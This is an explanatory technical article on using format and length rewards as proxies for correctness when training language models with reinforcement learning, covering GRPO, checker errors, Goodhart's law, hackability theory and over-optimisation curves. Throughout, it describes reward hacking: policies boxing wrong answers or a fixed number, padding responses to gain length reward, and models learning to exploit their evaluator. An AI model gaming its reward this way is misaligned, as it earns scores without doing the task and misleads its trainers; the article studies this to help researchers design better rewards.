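# Format and Length as Surrogate Rewards in Language-Model Reinforcement Learning

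## What are format and length rewards, and why use them?

Format rewards and length rewards are scoring rules for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, a scorer gives each response a number, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A format reward depends only on whether the response follows an output template, such as putting the final answer in a box. A length reward depends on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the response contains. Neither depends on whether the answer is right. Both are surrogate rewards, or proxies, which are scores that are easy to compute and check and that trainers use in place of the quality they want. Most of the experiments, which date from 2023 to 2026, use open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so they are better evidence about mechanisms than about what the strongest current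 models can do.

### A worked example

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem about coins. You have seven bags with the same number of coins in each. You find another bag, which holds 53 coins, and redistribute all the coins so that the eight bags hold equal numbers. You now have more than 200 coins. What is the smallest number you could have had before you found the eighth bag? With $n$ coins in each original bag, $7n + 53$ must be a multiple of 8, so $n$ can be 5, 13, 21, 29 and so on. At $n = 21$ the total is exactly 200, which is too few, so $n = 29$ and the answer is $7 \times 29 = 203$.

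Suppose a model writes four responses to this problem under a limit of 3,072 tokens, the limit Xin and colleagues used in training. Response A works through the values of $n$ and boxes 203. Response B stops one value too early and boxes 147. Response C reaches 203 but states it in a sentence without boxing it. Response D repeats itself until it hits the limit and never states an answer.

| Response | Tokens | Correctness | Format | Length | Format and length combined |
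|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 203, boxed | 768 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| B: 147, boxed | 1,536 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| C: 203, no box | 384 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| D: no answer | 3,072 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The correctness reward is 1 if a program called an answer extractor finds an answer in the box and that answer matches the reference. Response C has the right number but scores 0 because the extractor finds nothing to compare. A correctness reward of this kind therefore also tests format.

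The length column uses the formula of Xin and colleagues. Let $u$ be the length of the response as a fraction of the limit, and let $p$ be a turning point, 0.5 by default:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{u}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } 0 \le u \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{u-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } p < u \le 1 \end{cases}$$

The length reward rises to 1 at half the limit, then falls to −1 at the limit. The combined score is the sum of the format and length rewards, except that a response with a bad format scores at most 0. The incorrect response B therefore scores higher than the correct response A.

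### The training set-up

A language model starts out as a base model, trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This pretraining reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so a base model cannot distinguish preferred outputs from unwanted ones, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and treats the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model samples each response one token at a time, so the same prompt can yield different responses. On a mathematics problem, most of the tokens usually form a chain of thought, the working that precedes the final answer. The reward is the number that the scorer assigns to the finished response.

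In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and trainers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model then scores new responses, and these scores are the rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores responses by fixed rules. The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training models after pretraining. *Tulu 3* keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise.

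Both families commonly maximise the same quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the starting model. The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the objective as the policy's distribution moves away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. This weight varies considerably across papers. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 0.001 to train DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

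### One GRPO step by hand

Most of the experiments on format and length rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network to estimate how well a partly written response will turn out. GRPO does without that network and compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. For each response it computes an advantage:

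$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all $G$ responses in the group.

Take the correctness rewards of the four coin responses: 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. Response A gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73. The other three get about −0.58 each. (Some software divides by three rather than four inside the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. The signs stay the same.)

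Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. The update changes the network's parameters so that the tokens of response A become more probable in their context and the tokens of B, C and D become less probable. A clipping rule limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective in one update. The original formula also divides each response's contribution by its length, which affects how long responses grow. The procedure doesn't locate the mistake in a response, so the correct algebra in response C becomes less probable too, even though C's mistake was leaving out the box.

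The format rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A and B therefore each get an advantage of +1, and C and D each get −1, so the update pushes the policy equally towards 147 and 203. With the combined format and length score, the advantages are about +0.86 for A, +1.06 for B, −0.55 for C and −1.36 for D, so the update pushes hardest towards B, the wrong answer.

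A training update averages over many problems, however, not just one group of four responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, used 32 problems per step, with 16 responses to each. If the base model already solves a fair share of the problems, responses that finish and box an answer will be right more often than those that ramble until they reach the length limit. Rewarding the finished, boxed responses can then raise accuracy without anyone checking an answer. Whether it does depends on the base model and has to be tested.

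A group provides no training signal when all its rewards are equal, because each reward then equals the mean and every advantage is 0. According to *BFS-PO* (2026), the developers of DAPO, an open-source variant of GRPO, observed this for problems that a model always solves or never solves. DAPO therefore keeps only groups that mix right and wrong answers. A format reward likewise provides no signal once every response in the group has a valid box.

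### Why correctness is expensive to check

A correctness reward requires someone to supply a reference answer for every problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes these answers as often prohibitively expensive and presents a training method that uses them for only a fifth of the problems. *DE-Venus* (2026) treats the shortage of reference answers as a basic data bottleneck for RLVR.

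Existing reference answers need checking too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, drew 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with the database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed corrections and a second verified them independently. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%. Across five base models, training on the uncorrected examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

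For programming problems the reference is a set of tests, which can be just as hard to obtain. Guo and colleagues collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming competition sites. Because neither site publishes its original test cases, they had a language model write programs to generate tests, used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that exposed flaws in known incorrect solutions.

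Even with a good reference, the checker has to recognise a right answer in an unfamiliar form, such as 90° for 0.5π or "180 minutes" for "3 hours". In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give these examples and test three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. They also rejected correct answers more often when stronger models wrote them, which is a problem for a method meant to make models stronger.

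In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models regrade 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but that one common checker had marked wrong. Both graders judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be correct. This is a share of the rejected responses, while the 14% of Huang and colleagues is a share of the correct ones, so the two figures do not conflict. The most frequent cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

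Some problems have more valid answers than the dataset records. Zhu and Kang found such gaps in 9.0% of the mathematics problems they re-examined with GPT-5 Pro. One way to avoid this is to change the problems. *DAPO* (2025) uses only integer answers in its training data, so where an answer had the form $(a + \sqrt{b})/c$, a language model rewrote the question to ask for $a + b + c$. This produced 17,000 problems that are easy to mark, but it required a selection and rewriting stage.

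Some tasks have no single correct answer to check a response against. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their 26,000 mathematics questions because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. A formal proof checker can verify proofs written in its own language, but not those written in ordinary prose. They also name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct. For such tasks, they used human annotation and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

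Format and length rewards are appealing because they are simple to compute and work on any prompt for which the trainer can specify a template or a length limit. A format check doesn't require a reference answer or a judgement about whether the model's answer is equivalent to it, and a length reward requires only a token count.

### What a format checker tests

The prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Zero specifies that the model should put its reasoning inside "think" tags and its final answer inside "answer" tags. The model receives the format reward for following this layout, in particular for enclosing its reasoning in the think tags. Guo and colleagues wanted the reasoning clearly marked off so that people could read and analyse it, but they deliberately did not constrain its content.

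Xin and colleagues instead ask for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box, written with the LaTeX typesetting command `\boxed{}`. Their checker looks for the box, then uses the symbolic mathematics library SymPy to test whether the contents are a valid mathematical expression. The number 1, the fraction 3/2, the equation $x^2 + 12y = 1$ and the interval $(0, \infty)$ all pass. An empty box fails, and so does the malformed expression "x +* 2". The checker does not take the problem as input, so a model could get the full format reward on every question by boxing the number 1.

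The label "format reward" covers tests that vary in strictness. Zhu and Kang give a reward of 1 to any response that contains a box, whatever the box contains, to simulate a verifier that has degraded to checking only layout. A result from one such test may not hold for another.

### Aid, replacement and cost control

Trainers use format and length rewards for three purposes. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero the format reward is an aid to a correctness reward. Guo and colleagues add an accuracy reward, which compares the final answer with the reference or runs the code against tests, and a format reward, with equal weight:

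$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

If correctness and format are each scored 0 or 1, a correct answer without the tags gets a total of 1, the same as a wrong answer with them, and only a correct answer with the tags gets 2. The format reward therefore cannot make a wrong answer the best available response, as long as the policy sometimes finds a correct one.

This aid may not be needed. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which models quickly learned the desired format from an accuracy reward and a well-designed prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves out format rewards on the grounds that they can hinder exploration. The coin example suggests why a format reward may be redundant. The extractor cannot find response C's answer, so C already scores lower than response A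 on correctness alone.

Xin and colleagues use format and length as a replacement for correctness. They argue that a valid format is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer, and that length provides some further information, since a very short response may skip steps and a very long one may contain redundant or mistaken derivations. They report accuracy close to that of training on true answers, which they attribute to mathematical knowledge already present in the base model. Without a correctness term to keep response B's reward down, the method depends entirely on the correlation of format and length with correctness.

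Length rewards can also limit computation. Every token takes computation to produce, so a trainer may want shorter responses even if they are no better. Length then measures almost directly what the trainer wants to reduce, rather than acting as a proxy. The risk is that the policy shortens its responses by dropping steps it needed. The training run in *DAPO* sets an expected maximum of 16,384 tokens and allows another 4,096 with a penalty. Other schemes in the survey by Zhang and colleagues reward a response for hitting a requested length, or for being brief without losing accuracy. One encourages longer reasoning when the answer is wrong and shorter reasoning when it is right.

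Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding failure is reward hacking, in which the policy obtains a high reward without the behaviour the trainer wanted. RLVR eliminates this risk only where the program tests what the trainer cares about. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that RLVR eliminates it because a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker, but a rule that looks for a valid box is also verifiable, and response B satisfies it.

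## Why does optimising a proxy for correctness go wrong?

A proxy can track correctness well on the responses a model writes before training and badly on the ones it writes afterwards. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### The four variants

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. If you keep the longest of several solutions because longer solutions tend to be more thorough, some of those you keep will be long only because the model repeated itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the size of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for quality and noise that are independent and normally distributed. On average, the fraction of an above-average score that reflects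 quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, a solution that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 0.5 points better in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also mild, because quality still rises with the proxy.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Up to a point, longer solutions contain more working, but at the token limit truncation cuts off the answer and extra length does harm. The relationship can also fail because someone estimated it from too narrow a range of cases. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, so the model scores them higher at any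 length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and treats extremal failures as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy, or something that influences it, rather than selecting among existing cases. Before training, a model usually boxes an answer because it has finished its reasoning, and finishing also makes a correct answer more likely. Adding a box to a guess changes the format but not the reasoning. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' test scores. Similarly, if informative answers tend to be long, training for length can produce long answers that are no more informative.

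Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. An example is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras for the money. A model would do something similar if it worked out that the checker reads only the box and wrote filler that looked like reasoning.

A policy trained by gradient updates can show regressional, extremal and causal effects even if it has no goals. Making high-scoring responses more probable is a form of selection, so it favours noise in the score from the first step. Each update also changes what the model writes on other prompts, so later samples include responses that were rare at the start. If boxed guesses score well, the update makes them more likely whether or not the model represents the checker, and the result can look just like the cobra effect from outside.

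Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were too weak for such strategies. That assumption is less safe for stronger models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that a model can learn to treat its evaluator as separate from the task and to exploit the evaluator.

### When is a proxy hackable?

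Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make the true outcome worse. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward and the average true reward of a policy $\pi$. The proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

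$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Take a single problem, and count an answer as correct only if it is both right and boxed:

| Policy | Average format reward | Average correctness reward |
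|---|---|---|
| Always boxes the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Always boxes a wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Never boxes an answer | 0 | 0 |
| Boxes the right answer half the time, otherwise no box | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the set contains only the three "always" and "never" policies, format is unhackable because no pair of them has opposite rankings on format and correctness, although some pairs tie on one of the two. Adding the policy that mixes its responses makes format hackable, because that policy has a lower format reward than the policy that always boxes a wrong answer, but a higher correctness reward.

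Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy together with every slightly different version of it. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The set of all policies meets this condition, as do the set of policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward and the set of nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, however, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

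A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in different directions, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other. In an open set of policies, there is always room to move in that direction.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text generation with a token limit fits these assumptions if the state is the text so far. But a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of the possible policies, and these may not contain an open set, so the theorem may not apply to a particular language model. The format reward is still hackable for any model that can represent the two conflicting policies in the table.

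Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with high true reward and low proxy reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to reach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. By this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has lower true reward than the reference policy.

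Many different policies maximise a format reward. One that boxes the number 1 on every problem does worse than the starting model, while one that boxes the answers the model would have given anyway does better. The result of Laidlaw's test therefore depends on which of these policies training produces.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same linearity to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Each reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward increases as its point moves in that direction.

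If the proxy and the true reward point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the point reaches the boundary of the polytope, where it can keep raising the proxy only by moving along a face, which may lower the true reward.

In a simplified two-dimensional example, a response has room for ten lines, and a reward model gives 1 point for each line of working and 2 for each line of padding. Only the working helps correctness. Starting from an empty response, the score rises most steeply when two lines of padding are added for every line of working. Following this path fills the response with about 3.3 lines of working and 6.7 lines of padding, for a score of 16.7. The score can then rise only if padding replaces working, and it reaches its maximum of 20 when the response is all padding.

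Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in small artificial environments, such as grids in which an agent moves between squares, not in language models. The true reward peaked and then declined in 19.3% of the experiments. They also derived a rule for when to stop training, given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but stopping early lost 10–44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A trainer using a format reward would probably have to check some answers to estimate the angle.

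### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had already measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

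Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gold score followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the initial gain and $\beta$ the later decline, and each method has its own values for both. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed it with an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$.

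Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the simple regressional error described above cannot make the gold score fall.

The formulas date from 2022 and describe GPT-3 models, but later work has found similar curves elsewhere. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, note that researchers have since found a rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. They also examined the effect of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, which Aouad and colleagues used to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion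 parameters. The best attainable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). The predicted dependence on data explained about 95–99% of the variance in the peak gains. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so it remains to be seen whether the formula holds for reinforcement learning.

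More preference data cannot improve a format checker, because the checker does not learn from data. The gap between passing the check and being correct stays the same until someone rewrites the rule.

### When a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, where the proxy is more likely to be reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given KL divergence than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

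*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives conditions under which the penalty does and does not protect the true reward. The proxy is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The result depends on whether the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose the proxy's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the starting model, which is a heavy tail. If a policy moves 0.1% of its probability to responses with errors above 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by at least 1, and the KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻⁹), or 0.014 nats. Moving one millionth of its probability to responses with errors above a million also raises the average by at least 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. If the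 probability of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, which is a light tail, either change would produce a divergence of about 1 nat.

When errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the starting model. Nearly all its responses are as good or bad as before, and the true value does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the true value grow without limit.

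*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect, but if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

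If the reward models' errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent, and that the features that raised the error may also have lowered quality. They acknowledge another possibility, that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones did not.

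Neither of these theoretical results settles whether optimising a format reward will go wrong. The reward is always 0 or 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail, but its error is not independent of correctness. If an answer must be boxed to count as correct, every response counted as correct has an error of 0, and only the others can have an error of 1.

KL divergence also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. A policy can lengthen its responses just by lowering the probability of the token that ends them. The other tokens, even if they are padding, can keep the starting model's probabilities and so add nothing to the divergence.

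### Saturating and unbounded proxies

Suppose a model writes 100 responses. Sixty are well formed, with a valid box, and 50 of the 100 contain a correct answer. If format and correctness are independent, 30 of the 60 boxed answers are correct. The answer extractor misses the other 20 correct answers because they aren't boxed, so measured accuracy is 30%. Suppose the model is then trained on format alone until every response has a valid box, and its answers don't otherwise change. The extractor now finds all 50 correct answers and measured accuracy rises to 50%, although the model solves no more problems.

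The training signal then disappears, because GRPO gives every response in a group an advantage of 0 when their rewards are all equal. Suppose that each group has eight responses and that every response has the same chance of being well formed. Fewer than 2% of groups have equal rewards at 60% compliance, but 92% do at 99% compliance, and all of them do at full compliance. At that point, only a KL penalty, if the trainer uses one, still affects the policy. Xin and colleagues observed a plateau after about 15 steps of format-only training. In the geometric picture, the policy has reached a face of the polytope on which the proxy is constant, and no change to the policy can increase the proxy further.

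Length has no such natural ceiling. Suppose the reward is proportional to the number of tokens, and a group contains responses of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Later in training, a group might contain responses of 2,000, 2,001, 2,002 and 2,003 tokens. The advantages are exactly the same, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The incentive to write more therefore does not weaken as responses grow, and the policy can always add padding. Growth ends only near the token limit. Xin and colleagues saw responses approach that limit quickly when long ones were not penalised.

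A format reward is therefore a saturating proxy, while a plain length reward is one that training can keep increasing until responses are truncated. A saturating proxy can still leave a bad policy in place, because saturation stops the training signal whether or not the policy is good. For example, a policy that always boxes the number 1 also saturates the format reward. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe this more generally as a compression of many different behaviours into the same score.

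A trainer can also stop rewarding extra length past a certain point, as Xin and colleagues do by making the length reward peak at half the token limit. This limits how much padding the reward encourages, but a policy can still increase its reward by padding a 600-token solution with useless text until it reaches the peak at 1,536 tokens.

Adding another reward can allow learning to resume after a proxy has saturated. With a combined format and length reward, for example, length alone determines the advantages once every response in a group has a valid box.

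A bounded reward need not saturate in practice. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with Proximal Policy Optimization and compared several ways of transforming the reward model's scores. They measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, with a correction for length. This win rate was 0.1% with untransformed scores and 70.8% with scores transformed by a smooth curve that levelled off at 1.

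Clipping the scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0%, and the average response length rose from 899 to 3,096. One likely reason is that the running average rises with the policy's scores, which raises the clipping ceiling. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, however, so running statistics are not always harmful.

The smooth curve made less difference under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute its benefits partly to more stable training of the network that estimates future reward, and GRPO has no such network. GRPO's normalisation may be another reason. Where the curve flattens, the rewards in a group become nearly equal, but dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. The training signal disappears only when the rewards are exactly equal, which is common with a format check but rare with a smooth function of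 length.

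## Can a model learn mathematics from format and length alone?

Xin and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards for format and length, without checking answers against a reference. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics. It scored higher on average after this training than after training that rewarded correct answers. For three of the other models they tried, rewarding format and length worked less well than rewarding correctness. Some of the gain came from answers that the base model could already find but did not state in a form the answer extractor could read.

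### The experiment

The problems came from two collections, DeepScaleR and the training part of MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers capped responses at 3,072 tokens because the Qwen2.5-Math base models can handle only about 4,000 tokens in total.

They ran GRPO with three different rewards: correctness, format alone, and format combined with length. The format check and the length reward, with its turning point $p$ at 0.5 by default, work as described earlier. Written out, the combined rule is

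$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{length}} & \text{if the format is valid} \\ \min(0,\ R_{\text{length}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct, boxed answer of 300 tokens uses a fraction $u = 300/3072 \approx 0.098$ of the limit. Its length reward is $1 - (1 - 0.098/0.5)^2 \approx 0.35$, and its total reward is about 1.35. This is less than the 2 scored by Response B in the coin example, which was wrong but boxed and 1,536 tokens long.

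| Tokens | Length reward | Total, valid format | Total, invalid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 0 |
| 2,622 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3,072 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so any well-formed response between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens scores at least 1.8. The rule mainly penalises responses that are very short, very long or malformed. The policy gains nothing from a response of ideal length if the answer isn't boxed.

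### Results on the main model

For about the first 15 steps, format-only training raised accuracy as fast as correctness training did. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often made formatting errors, such as writing one boxed answer after another. Both rewards discourage these errors, because a correctness checker can only credit an answer it can parse. The errors had mostly disappeared by step 15, and accuracy under format-only training then levelled off.

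The table gives average percentage scores on three groups of tests. The main group is MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and two sets of American competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

| Training | Main tests | Less exposed mathematics tests | Science and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 5.2 | 36.2 |
| Correctness | 53.0 | 16.3 | 37.8 |
| Format only | 51.6 | 14.6 | 42.7 |
| Format and length | 56.8 | 18.8 | 47.5 |

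On the main tests, training on correctness raised scores by 16.4 points, and training on format alone raised them by 15.0. Adding a length reward to the format reward raised scores by another 5.2 points, 3.8 points above correctness training.

That 3.8-point lead is less secure than it looks because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Each problem counts for 3.3 points on that test and about 1.1 points in an average that weights the three tests equally. The lead therefore amounts to three or four AIME problems, and the 1.4-point gap between format and correctness amounts to little more than one. Two versions of the paper's abstract give AIME scores of 40.0% and 33.3% for the method, a difference of two problems.

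The evaluation used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes a score easier to reproduce but leaves only one attempt per problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each, sampling responses instead of decoding greedily. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between seeds, and moving one model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. The paper recommends at least ten seeds for tests the size of AIME 2024.

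The rise of 15 to 20 points over the untrained model is too large to dismiss as noise, but its size depends on how well the untrained model performs. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with settings tuned to the model and got 64.3% on MATH500, 56.2% on AMC 2023 and 20.7% on AIME 2024, an average of 47.1% rather than 36.6%. The comparison is inexact, partly because their AMC set has 40 problems and the one Xin and colleagues used has 83, but starting from 47.1% would reduce the gain from correctness training from about 16 points to 6.

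The prompt probably accounts for part of the difference. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text placed around a user's question, substantially lowers the accuracy of Qwen base models. Xin and colleagues used a template of this kind, so a model that merely learns to handle the template will appear to have learned mathematics.

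### Problems the model had not memorised

Another weakness of all three main tests is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had apparently seen many of the problems before. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH500, 42.2% of the AMC set and 20.0% of AIME 2024. It did so for none of the problems in AIME 2025 or a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, and for 0.4% of Minerva, a set of mathematics problems from 2022.

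Xin and colleagues used these last three sets to test whether their results depended on memorised problems. The sets are small, so it is clearer to convert the percentages back into problems solved:

| Training | AIME 2025 (of 30) | Minerva (of 272) | LiveMathBench (of 100) | Total (of 402) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Correctness | 5 | 47 | 15 | 67 |
| Format only | 5 | 44 | 11 | 60 |
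| Format and length | 7 | 63 | 10 | 80 |

Format-only training added 34 correct answers and correctness training added 41. Retrieval of memorised problems is unlikely to explain either increase. The case for the length reward is weaker. The model trained with it solved 13 more problems than the correctness-trained model, but almost all of that lead comes from Minerva, and it solved five fewer on LiveMathBench. If the two models' successes were independent, the difference between their totals would have a standard error of about 11 problems.

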